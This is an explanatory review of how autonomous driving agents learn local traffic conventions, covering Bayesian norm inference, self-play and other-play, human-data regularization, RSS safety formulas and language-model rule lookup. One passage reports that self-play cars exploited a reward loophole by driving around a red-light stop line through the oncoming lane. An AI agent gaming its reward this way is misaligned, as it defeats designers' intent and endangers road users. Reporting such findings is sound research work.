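An agent arriving in a new city may have to find out whether drivers there follow the Pittsburgh left, a custom in which oncoming drivers let the first left-turning car go when the light turns green. In this example, which uses invented figures, the agent starts with a 10% probability that the custom exists. Without the custom, giving way scores 1.39 points lower than driving on, so the exponential rule from inverse reinforcement learning predicts that 20% of oncoming drivers give way. If the custom exists, breaking it lowers a driver's score by 2.77 points. Giving way then scores 1.38 points higher than driving on, and about 80% of them give way.

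An agent is therefore four times as likely to see a driver give way if the custom exists, so each driver it sees give way multiplies the odds that the custom exists by four.

| Drivers who have given way | Odds that the custom exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |

If a fourth driver went straight through, the odds would fall by a factor of four and the probability would return to 64%.

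An 88% chance that the custom exists means about a 73% chance that the next driver will give way (0.88 × 80% + 0.12 × 20%). Even if the agent were certain of the custom, it could expect only 80% of drivers to follow it. In the narrow-street game, a driver needed to be at least 98.5% sure before going. The agent should therefore get ready to turn but wait until it can see that the oncoming car is holding back.

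The result also depends heavily on what the agent assumes about why the drivers stopped. If the three drivers were in one queue and the second and third stopped only because the first did, the three stops count as one observation, and the probability is 31%. If a traffic jam beyond the junction meant that 70% of drivers would have stopped anyway, seeing three drivers stop raises the probability only from 10% to 14%.

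Local drivers might also simply be considerate. If so, they would probably let a second car turn too, or one that arrived halfway through the green light, whereas the custom covers only the first car at the start of the green. The agent would learn more from those cases than from seeing a fourth driver let the first car go.

### When an agent learns too many norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated world where agents collect apples and keep a river clean. A newcomer watched three experienced agents and had to identify the five norms they followed from 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions.

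The newcomer also learned many norms that didn't exist. If a norm counts as learned once its probability reaches 95%, the newcomer learned 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it learned were real. That share fell with more observation, from 47% a quarter of the way through.

Some of the false norms came from coincidences. The others cleaned the river before more than 55% of it was dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was dirtier than that, and concluded that agents must not. An agent in traffic could make the same mistake. If the road was always too full during rush hour for anyone to turn left at a junction, the agent could conclude that drivers there disapprove of turning left at that time.

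Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A rule about a river that is 40% dirty applies in many of the same situations as a rule about one that is 30% dirty. The method updates each norm separately to save computing time, so evidence for one norm doesn't lower the probability it assigns to the other. In the left-turn example, the agent might infer both that drivers let the first left-turning car go and that they let every left-turning car go.

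The newcomer could also miss a norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay the agents who cleaned the river, but they had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 40%. On the road, a driver who wants to let someone turn may be unable to stop because another car is close behind. An agent that ignored the car behind would take the driver's failure to stop as evidence against the custom.

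Reactions to a breach could help agents learn a convention. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment and approval out of their experiments, but point out that both are evidence that a norm exists. If drivers honk at someone who doesn't let the first car turn, they probably expect people to let it turn. Silence is weaker evidence that there is no norm, as the experiments with queue-jumpers suggest.

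Learning from local behaviour becomes harder when many of the locals are also learning. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan regularly replaced old agents with newcomers who had to pick up the norms from the rest. Prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but agents didn't reliably pass on obligations, such as cleaning the river, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Newcomers saw fewer examples of obligations, and agents who were unsure of one sometimes gave up halfway through, leaving even less for the next newcomer to learn from. A road courtesy could disappear in a similar way if an agent learned mostly from other agents that were still unsure whether to give way.

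## Can agents learn conventions by practising with copies of themselves?

Recordings from a new city take time to collect, but a computer can simulate years of driving in an hour. Self-play uses this speed to train one program that controls every simulated car. Each car receives a reward for reaching its destination and a penalty for crashing, and the program adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. The drivers around it improve as it does, because they are all copies of it.

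Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain that once self-play has settled on an equilibrium in such a game, no opponent can exploit the resulting strategy. This guarantee doesn't extend to driving, where two drivers both want to avoid a crash and can do so in several equally good ways, but only if they both choose the same one.

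The two towns' opposite rules for the narrow street work equally well, so a program practising on a simulated copy of the street would earn the same reward for either. Chance events early in training would decide which rule it learns. If a few uphill cars happen to go first, waiting for uphill cars starts to earn more reward, and the habit reinforces itself. More practice makes the program better at following its own rule, but can't show it that the town uses the other one.

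### Twenty observations of the locals

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents in a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 separate training runs, the agents learned a convention of keeping left in some runs and keeping right in others. Agents did well with partners from their own run but worse with partners who had learned to use the other side.

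The remedy that Lerer and Peysakhovich propose is to show the agent a few actions by members of the group it will join. Training then maximises

self-play reward + λ × Σ ln P(observed action | situation)

The second term is imitation learning, and λ sets its weight. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to guide training towards the group's side of the road. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play didn't produce a competent driver. The observations only had to show which convention the group used, and the agent learned everything else through self-play.

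Too much imitation can lead agents to settle on an outcome that would otherwise be unstable. Suppose five agents choose between A and B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If imitating the data forces one agent always to choose A, the other four can settle on B. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing λ, the weight on imitation, during training to prevent this, although a constant weight worked in their experiments.

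Observations can also lead an agent to a convention that self-play would rarely find. In another of their games, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point, or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that went for the stag alone got nothing. Self-play never produced a pair that hunted together, because an agent that tried hunting early in training seldom had a partner who did the same. New agents often learned to hunt after seeing a moderate number of actions by agents that already did. The Pittsburgh left may be similar, since turning across oncoming traffic works only if the oncoming drivers already hold back.

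The "locals" in these experiments were other trained agents, which probably followed their conventions more consistently than people would. The convention of driving on the left or right can also be observed almost all the time, unlike a rule for narrow streets.

### Other-play avoids arbitrary conventions

Another approach is to train agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pull the same one, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine and always scores 1 with its own copy. A separately trained partner will probably have learned to pull a different one, so on average the two score only 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they score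 0.9 every time.

Other-play finds the tenth lever by shuffling the labels of the nine equal levers separately for each player during training. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" then seldom matches its partner. In general, other-play chooses the strategy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here J is the two players' expected score, π₁ and π₂ are their parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged.

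Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 24.0 out of 25 with themselves but 2.5 with agents from other training runs, because each run had invented its own code. In one case, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Shuffling the colours raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

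Twenty members of a board game club played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The researchers found the other-play agent's hints easy to understand, but not typical of experienced players. The agent had become easier to play with because it avoided private codes, but it had not learned the conventions that people use.

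This is why other-play can't find a local convention by itself. If the slope of a narrow street makes no difference to anyone's losses, "uphill" and "downhill" are interchangeable, like the nine levers, and agents trained with other-play avoid any rule based on them. Two such agents would almost always end up in a standoff if they had no other difference to use. If stopping makes an uphill driver lose 8 seconds instead of 5, the labels are no longer interchangeable, and the agents would choose "uphill goes first", but they would choose it in both towns, including the one where downhill cars go first.

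Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can fail even among agents trained the same way, because several incompatible strategies may tie for the best score and separate training runs may choose different ones. They add a method for breaking such ties, but point out that this line of research was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

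### GIGAFLOW and the reward designer

Designers can also steer self-play by rewarding the behaviour they want. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving system on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without human data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, produces 42 years of driving per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

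*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* calls its reward "minimalistic", but Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it. They also note that GIGAFLOW varied the training conditions at random. Nine terms may not be many for a driving system, but designers can build a convention into any of them.

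In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their work shows how the rewards and random variation affect the way the cars drive. The cars earn rewards for staying near the centre of a lane and facing in its direction. The map specifies that direction, so the cars don't have to work out which side of the road to use.

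The weights on most of the rewards vary at random from car to car, so some simulated drivers receive little penalty for crashing. Cars with a collision weight below a tenth of the maximum made up about 10% of traffic, but 49% of collisions involved at least one of them. An agent that practises among such drivers can't assume that everyone will be careful. But all the drivers learn together in the same run, so they can still converge on a way of deciding who goes first that nobody in Tartu uses.

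Sisask and colleagues tested this in 63 scenes where a car on a main road and a car on a side road would have collided if neither had changed speed. A line on the side road showed where its driver should give way. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the line, a different car yielded in only one scene. The agents had learned to settle priority reliably, but they apparently ignored the line that people use to tell who has priority.

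The reward contained no penalty for crossing the line, because a driver has to stop there only when someone else is coming. Sisask and colleagues say they haven't yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. A learner driver can understand "give way to traffic on the main road" in a few seconds, but a designer has to turn it into a formula that covers every junction.

Formulas can also leave loopholes. The cars lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

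Their system also got into the standoff from the narrow-street game. In CARLA, a driving simulator, it sometimes pulled out to pass another vehicle and met an oncoming car that the simulator controlled. Both braked, and neither moved out of the way. Copies of the same agent may have learned which of them backs down, but the simulator's car was not one of those copies. GIGAFLOW's agent, which was about ten times larger, rarely got stuck or ran red lights in the same tests, so these failures are not inevitable.

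### Adding 30 minutes of human driving

Designers can penalise an agent for driving unlike people instead of writing conventions into the reward. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that self-play agents may follow one another more closely than human reaction times would allow, because each has trained only with copies of itself. They added a penalty based on 30 minutes of human driving. In unfamiliar scenes with replayed human drivers, their agents collided in 14.65% of tests, compared with 27.3% without the penalty, but left the road in 9.25% of tests, compared with 7%.

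Those agents practised for only 140 million steps because the simulator was slow. Cornelisse and colleagues increased this to 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The researchers began with 200 nine-second recordings of a person driving a Waymo car and trained a network to imitate that driving. They then froze this human-like policy and trained a new agent from scratch by self-play. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward had no terms for lanes, speed or yielding.

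The penalty measures how far the agent's choices are from those of the human-like policy. In each situation, both assign a probability to every possible action. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ human(a) × ln(human(a) / agent(a))

Suppose the human-like policy yields 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time. If the agent does the same, D is 0. If the agent yields half the time, D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it yields only 5% of the time, D is about 1.91. The penalty becomes large when the agent almost never does what people usually do. D measures how much the two distributions of actions differ, but it isn't strictly a distance, because swapping the human-like policy and the agent's policy changes the result.

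Training multiplies D by 0.075, which keeps the penalty small. When two conventions earn the same reward, even a small penalty can lead the agent to choose the one people use. When copying the human-like policy would cause a crash, the reward can outweigh the penalty. This matters because the human-like policy on its own completed only 37% of the test scenes without a collision or leaving the road, while the agent trained with it completed 97%.

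*SPACeR* (2025) also keeps self-play close to human driving, but uses a large imitation model as the reference. Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough.

Besides the 30 minutes of human driving it imitated, the agent practised in scenes that used road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 other recordings. With only 10 such scenes to practise in, it caused a collision in 14% of tests. A team moving to a new city would therefore need plenty of information about the city's streets and traffic, even if it needed little human driving to imitate.

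### Results against replayed drivers

Cornelisse and colleagues tested their agents in three settings. In the self-play test, the agent controlled everyone in the scene. In the human-replay test, it controlled one car while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. In the third, the others followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead.

The table shows the results of the human-replay test on 10,000 new scenes. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the agent was moving towards that vehicle. SMART is an imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset and then fine-tuned in simulation.

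| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Completed without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
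| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half of SMART's rate. More data made little further difference to that rate. The at-fault collisions were also less severe, with the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. In the self-play test, the collision rate fell from 1.0% to 0.2%, compared with 6.1% for SMART.

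But the agent left the road more than twice as often with the 30 minutes of data, so it completed almost exactly the same share of scenes as before. The penalty may have pulled it towards the human-like policy's mistakes.

Collisions that weren't the agent's fault, calculated by subtracting at-fault collisions from the total, also rose, from 0.6% to 1.3%. Some of these may be an artefact of the test, because a replayed driver can't brake for a car going more slowly than the one in the recording. But the at-fault figure also leaves out collisions where the agent yields unexpectedly and a car hits it from behind.

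### Better manners or slower driving?

The agents with human data drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for those without. Ordinary self-play encourages rushing because the training method gives more weight to an early reward than a late one. In videos, the researchers saw the slower agents leave larger gaps, cut in less and yield at junctions, but they don't report how often an agent yielded to the right person.

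Some of the improvement may therefore come from driving at a human pace rather than from better understanding who goes first. Researchers could check this by training another agent without human data but with a penalty for driving faster than people do. If its at-fault collision rate also fell to 0.7%, the first agent probably learned little about priority from the human data.

The benefit was less clear in scenes that needed more coordination. Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed other paths most often. Against replayed people, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. The imitation model, SMART, had a rate of 2.7%, so the advantage over imitation had almost disappeared. Against the rule-based cars, which can react, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 2.8%. With three hours of data, it was 3.6%.

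None of these tests includes a person who can respond. A replayed driver sets off at the recorded moment even if the agent slows down to let them through, and doesn't hold back if the agent pushes in. A replay test can show whether the agent fits in with what people did around a different driver, but not whether it can negotiate with people. The rule-based cars do respond, but mainly to the gap ahead, and they wouldn't recognise an invitation to go first.

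### What another city's data would test

The tests also don't compare places. The human data and the test scenes both come from the Waymo dataset, and the results aren't broken down by city. The agent may have learned habits that drivers share almost everywhere, such as keeping a reasonable distance.

An agent could bring the wrong habits with it when it moves to a new place. When Wang and colleagues had their Boston model practise on a Singapore map, a KL penalty kept it close to Boston driving, and its success rate more than doubled, to between 87% and 94%. Five separately trained versions did as well with one another as with their own copies, unlike the agents that split into left and right in the traffic game. Wang and colleagues credit the shared human starting point. But because that starting point was Boston driving, all five could be wrong in the same way about what Singapore drivers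 expect. Their success rate fell when the other cars replayed recorded human driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to those drivers not following the conventions that the agents had learned together.

Replacing the 30 minutes of human data with 30 minutes from another city would test whether so little data can teach a local convention. Researchers could train two agents with the same reward and practice scenes, but base one agent's penalty on recordings from city A and the other's on recordings from city B, then test both agents in both cities. If each agent did better in the city its data came from, the data would have taught it something local. If both did equally well in each city, they would probably have learned only general human habits. The two cities should have similarly busy traffic that drives on the same side of the road.

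The 30 minutes of recordings would also have to include enough of the relevant encounters. If one recording in 50 showed two cars meeting on a narrow street, 200 recordings would contain only four such meetings, among about 18,000 actions. A network trained to imitate all those actions could easily miss the local rule. Researchers could instead pick 200 recordings of narrow-street meetings, including some where the uphill car arrived second.

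## Does it help to state the norms explicitly?

A network can easily fail to learn a local rule that appears in only a few of its training recordings. Designers can instead state the rule explicitly, either as a formula that limits what a car may do or as text for a language model to read.

### Right of way is given, not taken

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the duty of care, a legal principle that people should take reasonable care when they might harm others, into five rules: don't hit someone from behind; don't cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where you can't see far; and if you can prevent a crash without causing another, do so.

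Under the right-of-way rule, a driver with priority still can't ignore someone in the way. Suppose a car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. A driver on the other road now has a green light and therefore priority, but must brake if there is room to stop. The same applies if a pedestrian walks out against a red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

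RSS also lets a driver pull out in front of someone who has priority, as long as that person can stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this crucial in dense traffic. Drivers might find it normal in one city and rude in another, but RSS only checks whether it is safe.

To follow another car safely, the car behind must keep a distance of at least

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

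Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, might accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the assumed maximum braking rate of the car in front.

B is a natural value to set locally. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with ρ = 1 second, and a = 2 and b = 4 metres per second squared. If B is 8, the safe distance is about 34 metres. If B is set to 5 in a city where drivers rarely brake harder than that, the distance falls to 27 metres. With no limit on B, it rises to 46 metres, because the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would stop traffic from flowing normally, and argue that regulators should choose reasonable values. But the car could crash if the driver in front brakes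 harder than the chosen value, so a regulator who lowers B to suit local habits accepts more risk.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) tries to separate acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls this distinction fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, notes that the safety proof also assumes that other vehicles act responsibly.

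RSS helps less with deciding who goes first. If Ann and Ben meet head-on in the narrow street, both have to brake, which prevents a crash but may leave them in a standoff. The designer has to supply the priorities, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest basing them partly on the type of road. For example, pedestrians would have priority on a typical residential street, and cars would have it on a faster road with a pavement. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) objects that RSS doesn't explain what right of way is or when it passes from one driver to another. It argues that, without a more specific rule, most drivers give priority to whoever can occupy the space faster and more easily. A designer could enter "uphill goes first" for one town and "downhill goes first" for the other, but only if they already knew each town's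 rule.

### Giving a language model the driver's handbook

A language model can read local rules that nobody has turned into formulas. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that takes the local driver's handbook and text describing the driver's plan, the scene and anything unexpected. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, the system finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 uses those paragraphs to revise the plan.

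For example, a driver from California plans to turn right at a red light in New York City, and someone honks. LLaDA finds that the city prohibits right turns on red unless a sign allows them, and tells the driver to wait. When drivers behind a Californian in the left lane of a German motorway keep honking, LLaDA advises moving to the right.

LLaDA's advice can also be too simple. When an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German motorway, its advice is to move right. But in slow traffic, German drivers clear a path by moving left if they are in the leftmost lane and right otherwise.

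Li and colleagues showed 24 people eight examples of LLaDA's advice, along with the relevant law. Participants judged that the advice strictly followed the law in about 70% of their answers, and rated it very or extremely useful in 83%. The advice had only a tiny effect on driving plans. The researchers trained a planner on data from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. With LLaDA's advice, the planner's average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. Each test covered only three seconds, and most three-second stretches of driving probably don't depend on a local rule.

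LLaDA was also too slow to control a moving car, and it depended on accurate descriptions of the scene. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 400 publications, concluded that coordination based on such models still lacks verifiable real-time safety guarantees in open traffic.

### What happens when the model gets the wrong rule?

*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested how much a stated rule helps, using 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The models had to work out the country from the pictures.

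One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 57.9% of the questions correctly without help and 70.3% when given the relevant rule. Asking it to reason step by step without the rule reduced its score to 51.8%. The rule helped most with unfamiliar signs. On questions about what Japanese scenes showed, it raised the model's score from 16.4% to 82.4%. This was partly because the model could already see Japan's triangular stop sign but hadn't connected it with the rule.

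The rule's text sometimes gave away much of the answer. Another model, InternVL3-8B, scored 61.0% with the picture but no rule, 65.5% with the rule but no picture, and 77.2% with both. When Ma and colleagues supplied a rule that didn't match the scene, the models' scores dropped noticeably, which suggests that the models tended to rely on whatever rule they received. A car could likewise apply the wrong rule if its system placed it on the wrong side of a border.

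The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer without the rule text the way it would have answered with it. Its score without the text rose to 75.7%. But the training covered the same six countries as the test, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in other countries. Choosing the right answer also doesn't show that a model can negotiate with a driver who is reacting to it.

Finding the relevant law is difficult too. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and asked which features of a traffic scene each one covered. The model found 96% of the correct features, but only 19% of the features it chose were correct. For instance, it assumed that a provision mentioning traffic lights must also be about junctions. Training it with a structured list of road features raised the share of correct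 choices from 19% to 76%.

Jian and colleagues also used their system to monitor 20 automated driving systems on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. The team had designed the scenes to provoke violations, so the results don't show how often these systems break the law in ordinary driving.

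*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) warns that language models may invent rules or misread exceptions. It describes a safer alternative in which legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English that software can translate exactly into formal logic. That would work for the Highway Code, but handbooks are unlikely to include unwritten conventions such as the Pittsburgh left, so someone would have to identify these before they could be given to an agent.

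### A crossing game with 96 players

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such rules from people's behaviour. They recruited 96 adults to play a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. The two approach a crossing point at right angles and can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. A round lasts about six seconds.

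Each player starts with 50 points and loses 16.7 for every second spent changing speed, up to a maximum of 50 points. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, the car's player scores −100 and the pedestrian's player scores −150. If the car accelerates for one second and goes first while the pedestrian holds a steady speed, the car's player gets 83.3 points and the pedestrian's player gets 50, for a total of 133.3.

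The players took part in groups of three. In each round, two played each other while the third played a simple computer program, and nobody knew who their opponent was. This produced 3,456 rounds between people. The team varied the starting positions and speeds so that the car had an advantage in some rounds, the pedestrian in others, and neither in the rest.

Yang and colleagues then picked 6,924 moments from these rounds when a player had sped up, slowed down or held their speed. Five language models took over from the player for two seconds at each moment, choosing a target speed every half-second, while the other player moved as recorded. A neural network trained on the human games estimated how likely the two were to collide and how likely the model was to cross first.

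When given only a description of the game, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama increased the risk of collision without becoming more likely to cross first. Doubao increased both the risk of collision and its chance of crossing first. GPT reduced the risk of collision but was also less likely than people to cross first. Asking the models to predict the other player's next move made little difference. A prompt that made them put avoiding collisions ahead of winning reduced the risk but left them too cautious.

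### Three principles and how to measure them

The researchers compared rounds where the two players' combined score was high with rounds where it was low, and identified three principles that seemed to separate success from failure.

Outcome predictability means that both players can tell early who will go first. The measure is entropy, which is high when several outcomes are about equally likely:

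h = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum covers three outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide. If all three are equally likely, the entropy h is 1.58 bits. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, h is 0.57 bits. Entropy fell quickly in good rounds and stayed high until late in collisions. A threshold of 5.27 on the entropy summed over a whole round separated the best rounds from the rest.

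Value alignment means that one player presses on while the other gives way. Each player had a social value orientation, an angle that describes how much weight they give to the other player's outcome. In good rounds, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. A lower total meant that both players were racing, and a higher total meant that both were holding back.

In this game, the angle comes from how the players move and not from what they say they value:

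tan θ = other's reward / own reward

A player's own reward rises with their average speed so far and their current speed, while the other player's reward depends only on that player's average speed so far. The average speeds cancel out when the two angles are combined, so the angles add up to 90° whenever the two current speeds, scaled to a common range, average out to the usual speed. If one player is going 0.5 metres per second faster than usual and the other 0.5 slower, their angles might be 31° and 59°. Two players both moving at the usual speed could each have an angle of 45°, which also adds up to 90°, even if they were about to collide. The total can show that both players are racing or both are hesitating, but not that they have settled who goes first.

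Advantage awareness means recognising who is better placed to go first. A player who starts closer or faster should usually keep going. The car also has an advantage because its player loses less in a collision, and it was more likely to cross first even from balanced starting positions.

### What changed when the models knew the principles?

Yang and colleagues wrote the principles into a prompt. With this prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower risk of collision than people and were about as likely to cross first. Doubao crossed first more often without extra risk. GPT was still timid, but less so than with the other prompts.

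The language models were too slow to play live, so the team trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt, and had 24 new people play against them. The team told the players that the pairing worked as in the first experiment, and none suspected that every opponent was one of these networks. The table shows the average score per round. The paper reports the 68 points and the percentage differences between prompts; the other figures are approximations calculated from these.

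| Prompt behind the agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Predict the other player's move | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Fear collisions | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| Three principles | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| No agent (two people) | 42 | 42 | 84 |

With the three principles, the total was nearly four times the baseline's and 43% higher than when two people played. The agent's human partner gained more than the agent did.

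These totals depend heavily on collisions. A pair loses 250 points in each one and gains 120 in a typical round, so replacing a collision with a typical round adds 370. Avoiding one extra collision every ten rounds could explain the whole lead over human pairs. The result is valuable if the agent really does prevent crashes, but it doesn't mean the agent is 43% better at judging whose turn it is.

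The researchers also tested the principles separately. Each one reduced DeepSeek's estimated risk of collision against recorded players, and all three together reduced it most. Advantage awareness helped least in that test, and sometimes added nothing when combined with one of the other principles. But it made a large difference when an agent played a copy of itself, because a better starting position or the role of the car distinguished the two copies, as the slope does on a narrow street.

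### Do the norms have to be explicit?

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can't learn the logic of human coordination by imitating people's movements. They trained four agents on the human games, and all four scored lower than the agent with the three principles when the agents played one another. The agent trained only on the best rounds did worse than the three whose training also included less successful rounds, because its data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. This is a common problem in imitation learning.

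This is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't rule out better forms of imitation. The four agents used the same small network and a basic training method. None of them trained through self-play with a penalty for driving unlike people, a method that greatly improved on imitation in the driving simulations.

The "fear collisions" prompt casts more doubt on the conclusion. It contains no rule about who should go first, yet its total was 28% higher than the human pairs' total, and it closed about 85% of the gap between the baseline and the three principles. Most of the improvement in live play may therefore have come from taking collisions seriously, with the principles adding the last 12%.

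Even that 12% may not come entirely from stating the norms. The model with the three principles also got live readings of both players' angles and the entropy so far, while the other models got only positions, speeds and arrival times. The small networks that played live didn't have these readings, but they had learned from decisions made with them. The team could separate the two effects by testing one model with only the readings and another with only the principles.

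A further experiment trained two agents by trial and error, one of them with extra rewards for following the principles. That agent scored highest of the ten agents in a tournament, and during training its estimated collision risk fell to about 5%, compared with 15% for the other. But its reward also included the total welfare of both players and weighted collision risk twice as heavily. Either change could make an agent safer without the three principles.

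### Which principles might apply elsewhere?

All the human data came from people recruited by one team in Beijing, who played a keyboard game with fixed payoffs. Nobody tested the agents with players from anywhere else.

Predictability is probably useful everywhere, as the work on legible motion suggests, but different people may need different signals to predict what others will do. The New York drivers who met a slowly rolling car couldn't tell whether it was yielding. The threshold of 5.27 is unlikely to transfer even to a longer encounter, because entropy adds up over time. If the outcome were 90% certain throughout, the total would still pass 5.27 after about nine seconds, and the model would then be told in its prompt that the game was deadlocked.

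The idea that one party should go while the other waits also seems general, since it fits both equilibria on the narrow street. But it doesn't determine which party should go.

Advantage awareness is the most likely to need local settings, because it determines who should go first. Giving priority to whoever is closer or faster resembles the order-of-arrival rule that many drivers use, and may work in many places. The advice that cars should be assertive and pedestrians should yield is much less likely to work elsewhere, because it follows from the game's penalties and would be wrong at a zebra crossing. In Munich, drivers slowed much more often at some types of crossing than at others, so an agent may need different settings within a single city.

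Researchers could test this by replacing the crossing in the game with a narrow street on a hill, where the slope doesn't affect the scores. They could teach one group of players that uphill traffic goes first and another that downhill traffic does. An agent couldn't work out from the three principles alone which group it was playing with. If adding one sentence about the slope let the same agent do well with both groups, only that sentence would need to be specific to the local convention. The researchers should also give the agent the wrong sentence, to see whether it notices from the other player's movements that the rule doesn't apply.

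## When should an agent yield and when should it go?

An agent that isn't sure of the local rule can give way. On the narrow street, this is nearly always the right choice in a single meeting. But a visitor who always yields loses four times as much time as a local, and two agents that always yield never get past each other.

The confidence an agent needs before going depends on how bad a collision would be. If a collision costs C seconds and the other losses in the narrow-street game stay the same, the agent should go when the probability that the other party yields is above

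(C − 5) / (C + 10)

With C at 1,000 seconds, the threshold is 98.5%. For a slow delivery robot that can stop within a few centimetres, C might be only 50 seconds, which lowers the threshold to 75%. An agent can therefore go ahead more readily at walking pace than at 50 km/h.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots in crowds sometimes stop even though there is a way through. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every route forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes pointless detours.

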